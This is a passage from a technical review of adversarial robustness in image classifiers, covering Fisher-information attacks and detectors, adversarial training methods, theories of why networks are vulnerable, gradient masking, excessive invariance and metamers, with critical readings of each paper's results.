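
1. Draw a random unit vector v.
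2. Compute the gradient of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) with respect to r at r = ξv, where ξ is a tiny number. By the quadratic formula, this gradient is approximately ξFv.
3. Rescale the gradient to length one and use it as the new v. This is one round of power iteration, and one round is often enough in practice.
4. Set r = εv for a chosen step length ε, and add KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) to the training loss.

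With two classes, every product Fv points along the top eigenvector, so one round finds it up to the error of the approximation. The added loss compares two predictions of the network and needs no correct label, so the method can also use unlabelled images.

Most attacks instead follow the gradient of the loss −ln p_y for the correct label y. With two classes, this gradient is parallel to the top eigenvector of F, but with three classes the two can be perpendicular. For example, the logits x₁ + ln 2, 2x₂ and −2x₂ give probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 at the origin. F is diagonal there with entries 0.25 and 2, so its top eigenvector lies along x₂. The loss gradient for class 1 lies along x₁, because a small step along x₂ moves probability between the other two classes and leaves p₁ unchanged to first order.

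In this example, the Fisher direction is better for an attacker because it produces a tie with another class after a step of 0.35, compared with 0.69 along the loss gradient. But if the slopes along x₂ are 0.8 and −0.8, the top eigenvector still lies along x₂ and the tie comes only after a step of 0.87, so the direction that changes the distribution fastest is not always the shortest way to a different label.

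Chenxiao Zhao and colleagues used the Fisher matrix for both attack and defence in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2019). Their attack takes a step along the top eigenvector, and their detector uses unusual eigenvalues to identify adversarial inputs. This detection method is plausible for attacks that stop just past a decision boundary, where the probabilities are nearly tied and F tends to be large. However, an attacker who knows about the detector could evade it by continuing until the network is confident in the wrong class, and an ambiguous image can also have large eigenvalues.

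### The top eigenvalue as a robustness score

Zhang and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the average top eigenvalue over a set of images, which doesn't depend on any particular attack. To compare architectures in theory, they bound the stretching factor of the Jacobian by the product of the layers' stretching factors. From the form of these products, they predict that the four networks rank, from least to most robust, as DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

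Such a ranking is not very informative without the actual weights. If thirteen layers each stretch their input by a factor of at most 0.9, the product of these bounds is 0.25, while with a factor of 1.5 it is 195. On CIFAR-10, VGG16 had the smallest average eigenvalue instead of the second largest.

The table compares the measured eigenvalues with the success rates of two attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change to the input that alters the predicted label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated gradient steps and keeps the total change to each input value within a limit, here 8/255.

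| Network | Average top eigenvalue | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 55% | 95% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 23% | 89% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 39% | 97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14% | 56% |

VGG16 is the most robust network by all three measures. The eigenvalues don't predict the order of the other three networks. ViT-B/16 has the smallest eigenvalue of the three but the highest PGD success rate. Averaging the reciprocals of the eigenvalues gives the same order as the Carlini–Wagner attack, but agreement on four networks is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their scores could replace two existing measures "to some extent", but also call them diagnostic tools that complement attacks. The results support only their use as diagnostic tools alongside attacks.

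Zhang and colleagues also compared a normal ResNet18 with one trained on Carlini–Wagner examples. The average eigenvalue fell from 2.38 to 0.82, and the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 94 to 30 percent. PGD still succeeded on 87 percent of images. They discount the PGD result because the training used a different attack, but a measure meant to be independent of the attack should be judged on attacks that the training didn't use.

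Comparing eigenvalues between datasets is even less reliable. ResNet18's average eigenvalue was 5.95 on a set of medical images and 1.11 on ImageNet, yet the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 37 percent of the medical images and on 95 percent of the ImageNet images. The eigenvalue measures how fast the output distribution starts to change around an input, while the attack's success depends on how far away the nearest input with a different predicted label is.

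### Training along the top eigenvector

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, turned the top eigenvector into a training method, SCP. For every training image, SCP proceeds as follows:

1. Find the top eigenvector v of F from the C-by-C Gram matrix.
2. Move each input number by 8/255, up or down according to the sign of the corresponding entry of v.
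3. Train on both the original and the changed image, with the correct label for each.

The published algorithm doesn't choose between v and −v, which are equally valid eigenvectors. With two classes, one sign lowers the probability of the correct class and the other raises it, so an arbitrary choice can produce an image that is easier to classify. Evaluating the KL divergence or the loss for both signs would solve this with little extra computation.

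Wei and colleagues also tested SPP, which takes repeated gradient steps to increase the sum of the ordinary loss and the KL divergence from the original prediction. It uses no eigenvectors. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with four earlier methods for comparison. TRADES penalises the KL divergence between predictions for clean and perturbed images. MI-FGSM and PI-FGSM are variants of gradient-sign attacks, and AutoAttack is a standard combination of attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

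| Training method | Median top eigenvalue | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.144 | 78.9% | 62.4% | 46.2% |
| TRADES | 0.301 | 80.7% | 64.9% | 48.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 0.226 | 81.9% | 64.1% | 51.0% |
| PI-FGSM | 0.133 | 82.6% | 64.2% | 48.4% |
| SPP | 0.113 | 81.9% | 70.2% | 60.3% |
| SCP | 0.029 | 82.7% | 70.5% | 55.3% |

SCP and SPP clearly improve on the other methods here, but the improvement doesn't come specifically from a small top eigenvalue. SCP's median eigenvalue is about a quarter of SPP's, yet the two are nearly equal under AutoAttack, and SPP is better against Carlini–Wagner. TRADES has twice PGD's median but is more robust against both attacks.

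The AutoAttack scores also come from a fairly weak attack. Wei and colleagues limited the perturbation to a Euclidean length of 0.5, whereas the training steps of 8/255 per input number have a length of up to 1.74. The scores are therefore not comparable with published results for attacks of 8/255 per input number.

With the deeper ResNet-50, SCP's accuracy under AutoAttack was 72.5 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.0 percent for SPP. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, SPP was slightly ahead, at 24.9 percent against 24.3. Wei and colleagues suggest that the eigenvector is harder to estimate with so many classes and that a single step is less reliable when the network fits its data poorly. Both methods also did worse on ViT-B/16, where the input gradients varied more between batches.

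### Directions in which the data never vary

One possible reason training leaves networks so sensitive is that the data give them no information about directions in which the data don't vary. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that this can make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Their network has a single output, whose sign gives the class:

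N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)

The network has m hidden units. Each output weight uᵢ is fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m, and training changes only the vectors wᵢ, whose entries start as random values with variance 1/d. All training inputs lie in a subspace P with d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ dimensions in which the data never vary.

Gradient descent changes wᵢ only by adding multiples of training inputs, and these all lie in P. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to P therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training. At an input x₀ in P, the gradient of N adds up these leftover parts over the k active units. They are random and nearly perpendicular to one another, so they don't cancel. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of the gradient perpendicular to P has a length of at least

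√(kℓ/(2md))

If half the units are active and the data leave 90 percent of the dimensions unused, this is 0.47. The bound does not depend on d, whereas the length of an image grows as √d if its entries have a fixed typical size.

A large gradient alone doesn't prove that a short step can change the label, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed such a step. They add the leftover parts of all units with negative uᵢ and subtract those of all units with positive uᵢ. Moving in this direction pushes up the units that vote for the negative class and pushes down the others. The resulting direction doesn't depend on the input, so it is a universal perturbation, with only its sign and length left to choose. With high probability, a step of at most

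8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

changes the predicted class, where k′ is the number of active units that vote against the current prediction. For |N(x₀)| = 1, k′ = m/4 and ℓ = 0.9d, the bound is 48. An ImageNet-sized input with entries of about 1 has length 388.

The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)ln(m²d), which Melamed and colleagues describe as a limitation of their proof technique. The limitation is severe, because even if nearly all 784 dimensions of an MNIST image were unused, the condition would allow only three hidden units. Evidence for larger networks has to come from experiments.

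The mechanism suggests making the leftover weights smaller. Melamed and colleagues prove that two remedies reduce the gradient perpendicular to P:

- **Smaller starting weights.** If the entries of wᵢ start with standard deviation β, the perpendicular gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m) with high probability. Choosing β = 1/(d√2) brings it down to 1/√d or less.
- **L2 regularisation.** This adds a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of squared weights to the loss, where λ now stands for the strength of the penalty. Each training step then multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. After T steps, the upper bound on the gradient has shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^T.

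Regularisation can take a long time to work. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a regularisation strength of λ = 0.0005, training on ImageNet-sized inputs takes about 126,000 steps to reach the bound of 1/√d.

One experiment tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Attacks perpendicular to the data then needed longer steps, as did unrestricted attacks. Attacks within the 32 dimensions needed steps of about the same length as before, so smaller starting weights don't remove adversarial examples that resemble the data.

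Real images only approximately fit the assumption that the data lie in a subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 dimensions contain 90 percent of the variance of CIFAR-10, and 216 contain 95 percent. The images still vary a little along the remaining dimensions, so gradient descent changes the weights there too, although perhaps slowly.

### Slow learning along low-variance directions

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to this slow learning. They call high-variance directions on-manifold and low-variance directions off-manifold. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), gives the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and distinguishes most birds from most insects,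 but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak varies much less, but the classifier needs it to separate the overlapping cases.

Gradient descent learns the weights of low-variance features slowly because the loss curves less along them. The steepest curvature limits the learning rate, which is then too small for the flat directions. Suppose the loss is quadratic, with curvatures of 1 and 0.0001 for two weights. With a learning rate of 1, the error in the first weight disappears in one step, but reducing the error in the second tenfold takes about 23,000 steps.

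A classifier can reach perfect accuracy long before its decision boundary is well placed. Suppose one class has x₂ = 1 and values of x₁ from −1 to 9, and the other has x₂ = −1 and values of x₁ from −9 to 1. The score x₁ + 1.2x₂ classifies every point correctly, but the points nearest the boundary are only 0.13 away. If the classifier used only x₂, every point would be at distance 1 from the boundary.

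Haldar and colleagues prove the difference in learning speed for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. In their experiments, training for longer or using a second-order optimiser, which adjusts for curvature, made networks considerably more robust without adversarial training. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, suppressed these gains. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the fact that training with batch normalisation tends toward equal margins at all training points rather than the largest possible minimum margin.

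This account differs from that of Melamed and colleagues on how strongly the network should respond to low-variance directions. It should respond less if its sensitivity there is left over from random starting weights, but more if those directions contain useful features that it has learned poorly. L2 regularisation helps in the first case but can hurt in the second, because it most easily shrinks the weights that the data influence least. Both problems could occur in different directions in the same network, so a useful experiment would measure the effect of each remedy separately for directions with different amounts of variance.

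### Feature compression

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, offer a third explanation. They argue that a network bases its decision on a few compressed features, so an attacker needs to change only those features, not everything that distinguishes the classes. The idea goes back to Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, who describe fragility as a necessary consequence of compression, such as reducing the 784 pixels of an MNIST image to ten outputs.

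*Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026) gives a theorem for linear networks. The inputs are x = Az, where z ranges over all 2^d vectors with entries 1 or −1, and A is a random matrix with standard Gaussian entries. The last entry of z is the label. With high probability, inputs from different classes are at least a distance proportional to √d apart, but for each input, a perturbation of bounded length changes the network's prediction.

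The proof depends on how a linear network recovers the last entry of z. It has to ignore the first d − 1 columns of A, so it can use only the direction q perpendicular to all of them. The last column of A has length about √d, but its component along q is a single Gaussian number, typically of size about 1. Changing that component is enough to change the label, so the attack can be shorter than the distance between classes by a factor of about √d.

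Gao and colleagues trained ten such networks with d = 12 and measured the cosine of the angle between the network's sensitive direction and the direction separating the classes. A short attack can succeed when this cosine is small. In nine networks, the cosine ranged from 0.17 to 0.60 and was within 0.05 of the predicted value. The tenth didn't meet the condition required for the theory to make a prediction.

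The theorem compares a linear network with the best classifier of any kind, so some of the gap may reflect the limits of linear functions rather than something networks learn in training. A classifier can also compress its inputs and still be robust. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the robust classifier uses only x₂ and the fragile one uses the score x₁ + 1.2x₂, so both compress two inputs into one and have one sensitive direction. Robustness depends on whether that direction matches the way the classes actually differ, which can't be determined from the rank of F.

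### Gradient masking

A small F at an input doesn't show that nearby inputs are safe. Take a classifier with a single input x and the logit difference

s = 5 − 100·max(0, x − 0.01)

At x = 0 the slope is zero, so F is zero. But the label changes at x = 0.06, and at x = 0.11 the network is 99.3 percent confident in the wrong class. Replacing 0.01 with 1 moves the label change to x = 1.05 and leaves F at x = 0 the same. An attack that follows the gradient from x = 0 fails in both cases, even though the label change in the first case is only 0.06 away.

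In gradient masking, a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the errors near the input. Extreme confidence can have the same effect. If the logit margin is 110, the probability of the other class is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed loss gradient is then zero even if the logits respond strongly to the input. In that case, an attack on the logit difference would still work.

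In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six completely and the seventh partly. So even when the top eigenvalue is small, it is worth trying attacks from several random starting points, attacks without gradients and adversarial examples made for other networks. If all of these fail, there may still be errors nearby unless a certified radius rules them out.

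Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, argue that ordinary training doesn't lead to a Jacobian of zero in any case. Within a linear region of a ReLU network, the logits are f(x) = Jx + b. Weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation, limits the length of b to some number B. If the logit of the correct class y exceeds that of class c by at least γ, then

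(J_y − J_c)·x ≥ γ − √2·B

where J_y and J_c are the rows of J for the two classes. With γ = 5 and B = 1, the right-hand side is 3.6. The Jacobian can't be zero, and neither can F, because the logit difference changes along the direction of x itself. If √2·B is larger than γ, however, the inequality doesn't rule out a zero Jacobian.

Walker and colleagues prove that, among classifiers with a nonzero Jacobian J and limited constant terms, the most robust are those in which every row of J is a multiple of the input x. Their proof assumes that the linear formula at x holds across the whole input space. In a ReLU network, it holds only within the linear region containing x, so the theorem doesn't give the distance to a real adversarial example.

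Walker and colleagues also trained a fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST images with adversarial training, weight decay and a penalty on the size of the Jacobian. With a weak penalty, the Jacobian grew during training. Only a strong penalty brought it to zero, and the network then performed much worse.

A zero Jacobian at the training images isn't harmful in itself. Let s be 5 for x above 0.1 and −5 for x below −0.1, with a straight line between. If all the data lie at −1 and 1, the Jacobian is zero at every data point, the network classifies every point correctly, and no step shorter than 1 changes a label. Such a network needs large constant terms on both sides and a steep slope between them, and weight decay penalizes both.

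## Excessive invariance: changes that matter but go unnoticed

The Fisher matrix shows which small steps leave a prediction unchanged, but not whether the prediction should have changed, which depends on the oracle. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the oracle's label changes to another proper class while the network's label stays the same. Experiments usually use a group of people as the oracle, and the researchers must decide how many of them have to agree. Tramèr and colleagues count a label as changed if at least 70 percent choose the same new label.

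### Exchanging the content of an image

To find such inputs, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible classifier. It turns the d numbers of an image into d output numbers, and every layer can also run backwards. The first C outputs, z_s, are the logits. The other d − C outputs, z_n, play no part in the prediction. Given two images A and B, the attack has three steps:

1. Run both images through the network.
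2. Combine z_s from A with z_n from B.
3. Run the network backwards on the combination to get a new image.

Combining the logits of one image A with the remaining outputs of another image B, then inverting the network, gives a new image with exactly the same logits as A. For example, suppose a network takes two numbers and computes a logit z_s = x₁ + x₂ and a second output z_n = x₁ − x₂. The input A = (3, 1) gives 4 and 2, and B = (0, 6) gives 6 and −6. Combining the 4 from A with the −6 from B and inverting the map gives (−1, 5), which has the same logit as A.

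On both MNIST and ImageNet, the new images looked like B, so an image's content could be changed to almost anything without changing the logits. The network was a reasonably good classifier, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5 percent, compared with 30.4 percent for ResNet18 and 24.7 percent for ResNet50. Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked an ordinary ResNet152, using gradient descent to approximately match another image's logits, and found the same failure. The ImageNet evidence consists of example images, so it does not show how often people would label such images differently.

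Another experiment used points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. The task was to tell which sphere a point came from. The length of the input determines the true label exactly, so no human judge was needed. The invertible network reached 100 percent accuracy, but the attack revealed planes in which a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

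### Why training leaves relevant features unused

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p_y over the training images. Suppose every training image of a digit has a background texture that identifies its class. A network can then reach a loss near zero by using the texture alone, and using the shape as well would barely lower the loss further.

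Mutual information, written I, makes the argument precise. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The invertible network loses no information, so

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

where the last term is what z_n adds once z_s is known. With ten equally common digits, the label contains log₂10 = 3.32 bits. If the logits encode the texture, I(y; z_s) is already 3.32 bits and the last term is zero. But z_n can contain the shape, which on its own also provides 3.32 bits. If the texture later disappears, the logits become useless even though the image still shows a perfectly clear digit.

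The proposed remedy, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from z_n. For one image, the loss is

L = −ln p_y(z_s) + ln r_y(z_n)

where r_y is the probability that the second classifier gives the correct label. Training adjusts the second classifier to increase L and the main network to decrease it. The main network therefore has to predict the label from z_s while removing information about it from z_n. A further term encourages the entries of z_n to follow independent Gaussian distributions.

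The logits z_s contain all the label information in the changed images if z_n contained none before the change, the change adds none to it, and the change doesn't create label information that is available only from z_s and z_n together. Predictions can still be wrong under these conditions. If the change swapped the logits for 3 and 5, the logits would still contain all the label information, but every 3 and 5 would get the wrong label.

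Jacobsen and colleagues tested the new loss on two altered versions of MNIST. In one, the position of a single added pixel indicated the class during training, and the test images lacked this pixel. In the other, the background texture indicated the class during training, and the test images had random textures. All the networks had training errors below 1 percent.

| Network and loss | Test error, pixel removed | Test error, random textures |
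|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

Jacobsen and colleagues report an improvement of about 38 percentage points in the pixel test, but this is relative to the ResNet. For the same invertible network, the new loss lowers the error by 22 points in the pixel test and 14 points in the texture test. This is good evidence that the choice of loss contributes to excessive invariance, but the network trained with the new loss still relies on the pixel, since it misclassifies a third of the digits when the pixel is removed. In the content exchange on MNIST, replacing z_n after training with the new loss altered a digit's style but no longer its identity.

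### The trade-off with robustness

A defence against adversarial examples tries to keep the prediction constant within a distance ε of each training image. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this can cause excessive invariance. Their argument concerns an image x that the classifier labels correctly:

1. Some change of size ε* is the smallest that turns x into a proper example of another class. Call the result x₂.
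2. The chosen norm does not match human similarity, so some other image x₁ has the same true label as x but is further away than x₂.
3. The classifier gives the same label to every input within ε of x.
4. If ε is at least ε*, the ball contains x₂, and the classifier must label x₂ wrongly.
5. If ε is smaller than ε*, the ball contains neither image. The classifier may then change its label at x₁, where it should not.

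Because the error at x₂ is certain but the error at x₁ is only possible, the argument shows only that no single radius guarantees the right label for both images. A classifier can still avoid both errors, as a perfect one does.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance "aligned with the oracle" if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance and one labelled example per class, every image could be classified correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

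No ordinary norm can be aligned if two classes share a boundary, because some images with different labels are then arbitrarily close together. A mismatch is therefore almost certain, and its practical importance depends on how many real images lie within the defence's radius of an image with a different label.

Euclidean distance can be a very misleading measure of how much a photograph has changed. Tramèr and colleagues show a change of length 19 that replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and random noise of the same length that is imperceptible. A classifier that is constant over all changes of length 19 would give the same output for the goldfinch and the pineapple.

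### People and classifiers on altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues measured the problem on MNIST, the only image task on which networks were then substantially robust. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training images of other classes, shifted and rotated them slightly, and chose the one closest to the test digit. It then made the test digit more like that image. One version of the program changed few pixels, 25.9 on average when it succeeded. Another limited the change in each pixel to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

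Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. All the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered test images. The table shows how often the altered images received a new label from at least 70 percent of the people who saw them.

| Change to the digit | By program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 55% | – |
| Each pixel by at most 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Each pixel by at most 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

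The program's success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many digits can change label within the limit. At a limit of 0.4, a person found such a change for nearly nine in ten digits.

The researchers then gave the program's successful images to several classifiers and counted how often their predictions matched the new human labels. ABS and Binary-ABS classify a digit by comparing it with a learned model of each class. The sparse defence is designed to resist changes to a few pixels, and the two PGD networks were adversarially trained with different limits.

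| Classifier | Few pixels | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse defence | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| PGD, up to 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD, Euclidean length up to 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Every defended classifier agreed with people less often than the undefended one. The percentages in the three columns match samples of 55, 21 and 37 images, so small differences between the defences mean little. Some tests also used larger changes than a defence was meant to withstand. But the gap between the undefended network and the others is consistent, and it grew when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks to withstand increasingly large changes.

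The clearest case is a certified classifier, whose designers had proved that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct prediction on 87 percent of the test images. On all 100 images that the program altered within this limit, including those that people did not relabel, the classifier gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. The proof is correct, but if a change within the limit leads people to relabel a certified digit, the proof guarantees that the classifier will keep the old label and be wrong.

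### Is the norm at fault, or robustness?

These results arguably count against the choice of norm and radius rather than robustness itself, because a constant prediction over a region is an error only if the true label changes within it. A limit of 0.4 per pixel on MNIST is extreme, since at 0.5 an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell them apart.

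A simple model by Tramèr and colleagues supports the reply. The true class z is 1 or −1, and one feature, x₁ = z/2, always reveals it. Another feature, x₂, is also 1 or −1 and should be almost unrelated to the class, but in a tidied dataset it nearly always equals z. A classifier that uses only x₂ remains accurate on that dataset even when an attacker may change each input by up to 0.99. But moving x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49 changes the true class, and the classifier's prediction stays the same. If the attacker's limit is below 0.5, a classifier can use x₁ and be both robust and correct.

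The model also explains why overly robust classifiers do well on ordinary test data. Cleaned datasets contain features that don't define the class but still predict the label, even under large changes to the input. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, even when each pixel can change by 0.4. Training with small rotations and shifts, which should not affect the label, made networks agree with people more often on the altered digits, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

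For photographs, the usual limits on pixel changes are smaller relative to what people notice. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 per pixel value can mislead people on CIFAR-10, about three times the common limit of 8/255. This suggests that a network whose prediction stays constant within 8/255 would seldom be wrong because the correct label had changed. An aligned distance may be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, but it is much easier to choose a radius small enough to exclude label changes.

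A conservative radius removes the guaranteed errors but may leave others. Even networks trained against MNIST changes below 0.1 per pixel agreed with people less often than the undefended network did on images altered by 0.3 or more. No label change within the training radius forced this disagreement. Training for constancy close to the data apparently also made the networks less responsive further away, which the trade-off argument doesn't predict.

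### Metamers

The MNIST attack requires a person or program to propose a meaningful change. Another method finds metamers for the network and has people judge the differences between them. Two different inputs are metamers for a system if it responds to them in the same way. The term comes from colour vision, where physically different mixtures of light can look identical.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for many networks. They started with an image of white noise and changed it by gradient descent to reduce

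‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A and A′ are the activations at a chosen layer for a natural image and for the changing image. After 24,000 steps, they kept a metamer only if its activations matched those of the natural image better than random pairs of images matched, and if the network gave both images the same label. The match is approximate, but it carries forward to later layers and the final prediction.

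People then sorted natural images and metamers into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and clock. They saw each image for 0.3 seconds, and no one saw both a natural image and its metamer. Feather and colleagues required only that the metamer be recognisable as the same kind of object, not that it be indistinguishable from the natural image, because a person may notice differences in lighting that have nothing to do with recognising a bear.

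The first tests covered five networks trained on ImageNet and five trained on larger collections. In AlexNet, for example, the layers ranged from the early convolutions to the final output. Metamers from early layers closely resembled the original images, and people recognised them well. Many metamers from late layers looked like noise, and recognition fell towards chance (6.25 percent), whereas people recognised about 89 percent or more of the natural images.

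Neither the labels used in training nor a preference for texture explains the result. Late-layer metamers were also unrecognisable for networks trained without labels, and for networks trained on images whose textures had been altered to make the networks rely more on shape. Those from two networks for recognising spoken words were unrecognisable too, and sounded like noise.

Feather and colleagues gave one network's metamers to other networks, which, like people, often failed to recognise them. Across 219 combinations of network and layer, recognition by other networks correlated strongly with recognition by people. Much of the excessive invariance therefore seems specific to each network and unnecessary for the task.

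Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable in every vision network tested, while training on random noise of the same size did not. But people still recognised late-layer metamers less well than natural images. More robust networks didn't reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.73, mainly because the adversarially trained networks differed as a group from the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

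This benefit is compatible with the harm that Tramèr and colleagues found, because the experiments measure different things. The altered digits are close to real digits and people give them a definite new label, whereas metamers start from noise and many have no recognisable content. Most late-layer metamers would therefore not count as excessive invariance under the definition by Tramèr and colleagues. Adversarial training can both reduce the number of noise-like images that match the activations for a cat image and make the final label less responsive to small changes that turn a 3 into a 5.

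### Matching several networks, or only one unit

If much of the invariance is specific to one network, an image that matches the activations of several networks at once should be more recognisable. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They adjusted one image for ten steps on one network, then ten on the next, for 40,000 steps in total, matching activations at layers 20, 50 and 80 percent of the way through each network.

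Groups of convolutional networks produced clear late-layer metamers. The networks used for evaluation recognized 42 percent of late-layer metamers on average, compared with usually less than 20 percent in earlier experiments. Groups of ordinary vision transformers did much worse. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks often misclassified them.

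Lukas and colleagues describe some of these images as recognisable to people, but they scored the images with about 25 other networks and ran no human trial. The earlier correlation between human and network recognition makes the claim plausible, but that correlation may not hold for natural-looking images, on which people and networks seem to differ. Matching more networks also adds constraints on the image. The experiment can show which invariances the networks share, but each network still has invariances of its own.

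*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* relaxes the matching requirement instead. Its method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, searches for very different images that preserve one unit's response, and can measure the difference in the pixels or at an earlier layer. An evolutionary algorithm varies the 4,096 numbers that control an image generator, keeps the variants that best combine a large difference with a steady response, and repeats. Because this needs no gradients, it can be used on systems whose internal calculations are inaccessible, such as neurons in a brain.

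When the search targeted the output units of a ResNet50, maximising the difference in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, maximising it in a middle layer changed texture, and maximising it in a deep layer changed pose. In a test with 25 people and a set of other networks, searching with deeper layers made images from an adversarially trained ResNet50 harder to recognise and images from a standard ResNet50 easier to recognise. The advantage of adversarial training was therefore smaller at deeper layers.

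This supports the finding that adversarial training improves only some of a network's invariances, but the method is a loose test of whether a prediction stays the same. In the trial on 77 output units, the response fell by 34 percent on average, and the search placed no limit on the other units. If the target logit fell from 10 to 6.6 while a single rival stayed at 5, the probability of the target class would drop from 99.3 to 83 percent. The image generator was also trained on natural images, so the search tends to find natural-looking changes, a bias that Feather and colleagues avoided.

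### The dimension of a confidently classified set

Metamers show what some ignored changes look like, but not how many inputs receive the same confident prediction. Level Set Traversal found long paths of high confidence between chosen images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the whole region. They define the perceptual manifold of a class c as all images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, for which p_c exceeds 0.9. To sample it, they proceed as follows:

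1. Draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 1.
2. Take a gradient step that increases ln p_c, and move any out-of-range pixel value back to the nearest limit.
3. Repeat until p_c exceeds 0.9.

With up to a million samples per class, they estimated the dimension of the set in two ways. The first was the participation ratio of the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix, which counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. The second compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In a set of dimension D, half of the samples have a second neighbour at least 2^(1/D) times as far away as the first. This factor is 1.035 for 20 dimensions and 1.0014 for 500.

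| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Confident set, standard network | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Confident set, most robust networks | About 250 | About 150 |

For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. The values for CLIP were similarly high, even when a meaningless string of letters replaced the description.

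Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had confident sets that were lower-dimensional and farther from random noise. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that high-dimensional confident sets cause adversarial vulnerability, because a set that fills most of the input space is close to every image. They illustrate this with a filled D-dimensional ellipsoid in d-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid includes the term (d − D)/6. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, this term falls from about 470 to 2 as D rises from 250 to 3,060.

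The estimates describe how the samples spread out within the confident set, not the set's dimension in the ordinary sense. If p_c is continuous and exceeds 0.9 at some image inside the permitted range, it also exceeds 0.9 in a small ball around that image, so the set has all 3,072 dimensions however robust the network is.

That spread depends heavily on the starting noise. One million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size, nearly the same as the values for the standard networks. If a short step from any noise image is enough to reach high confidence, the samples remain almost pure noise. The short distance is a striking fact about standard networks, but the participation ratio adds little to it.

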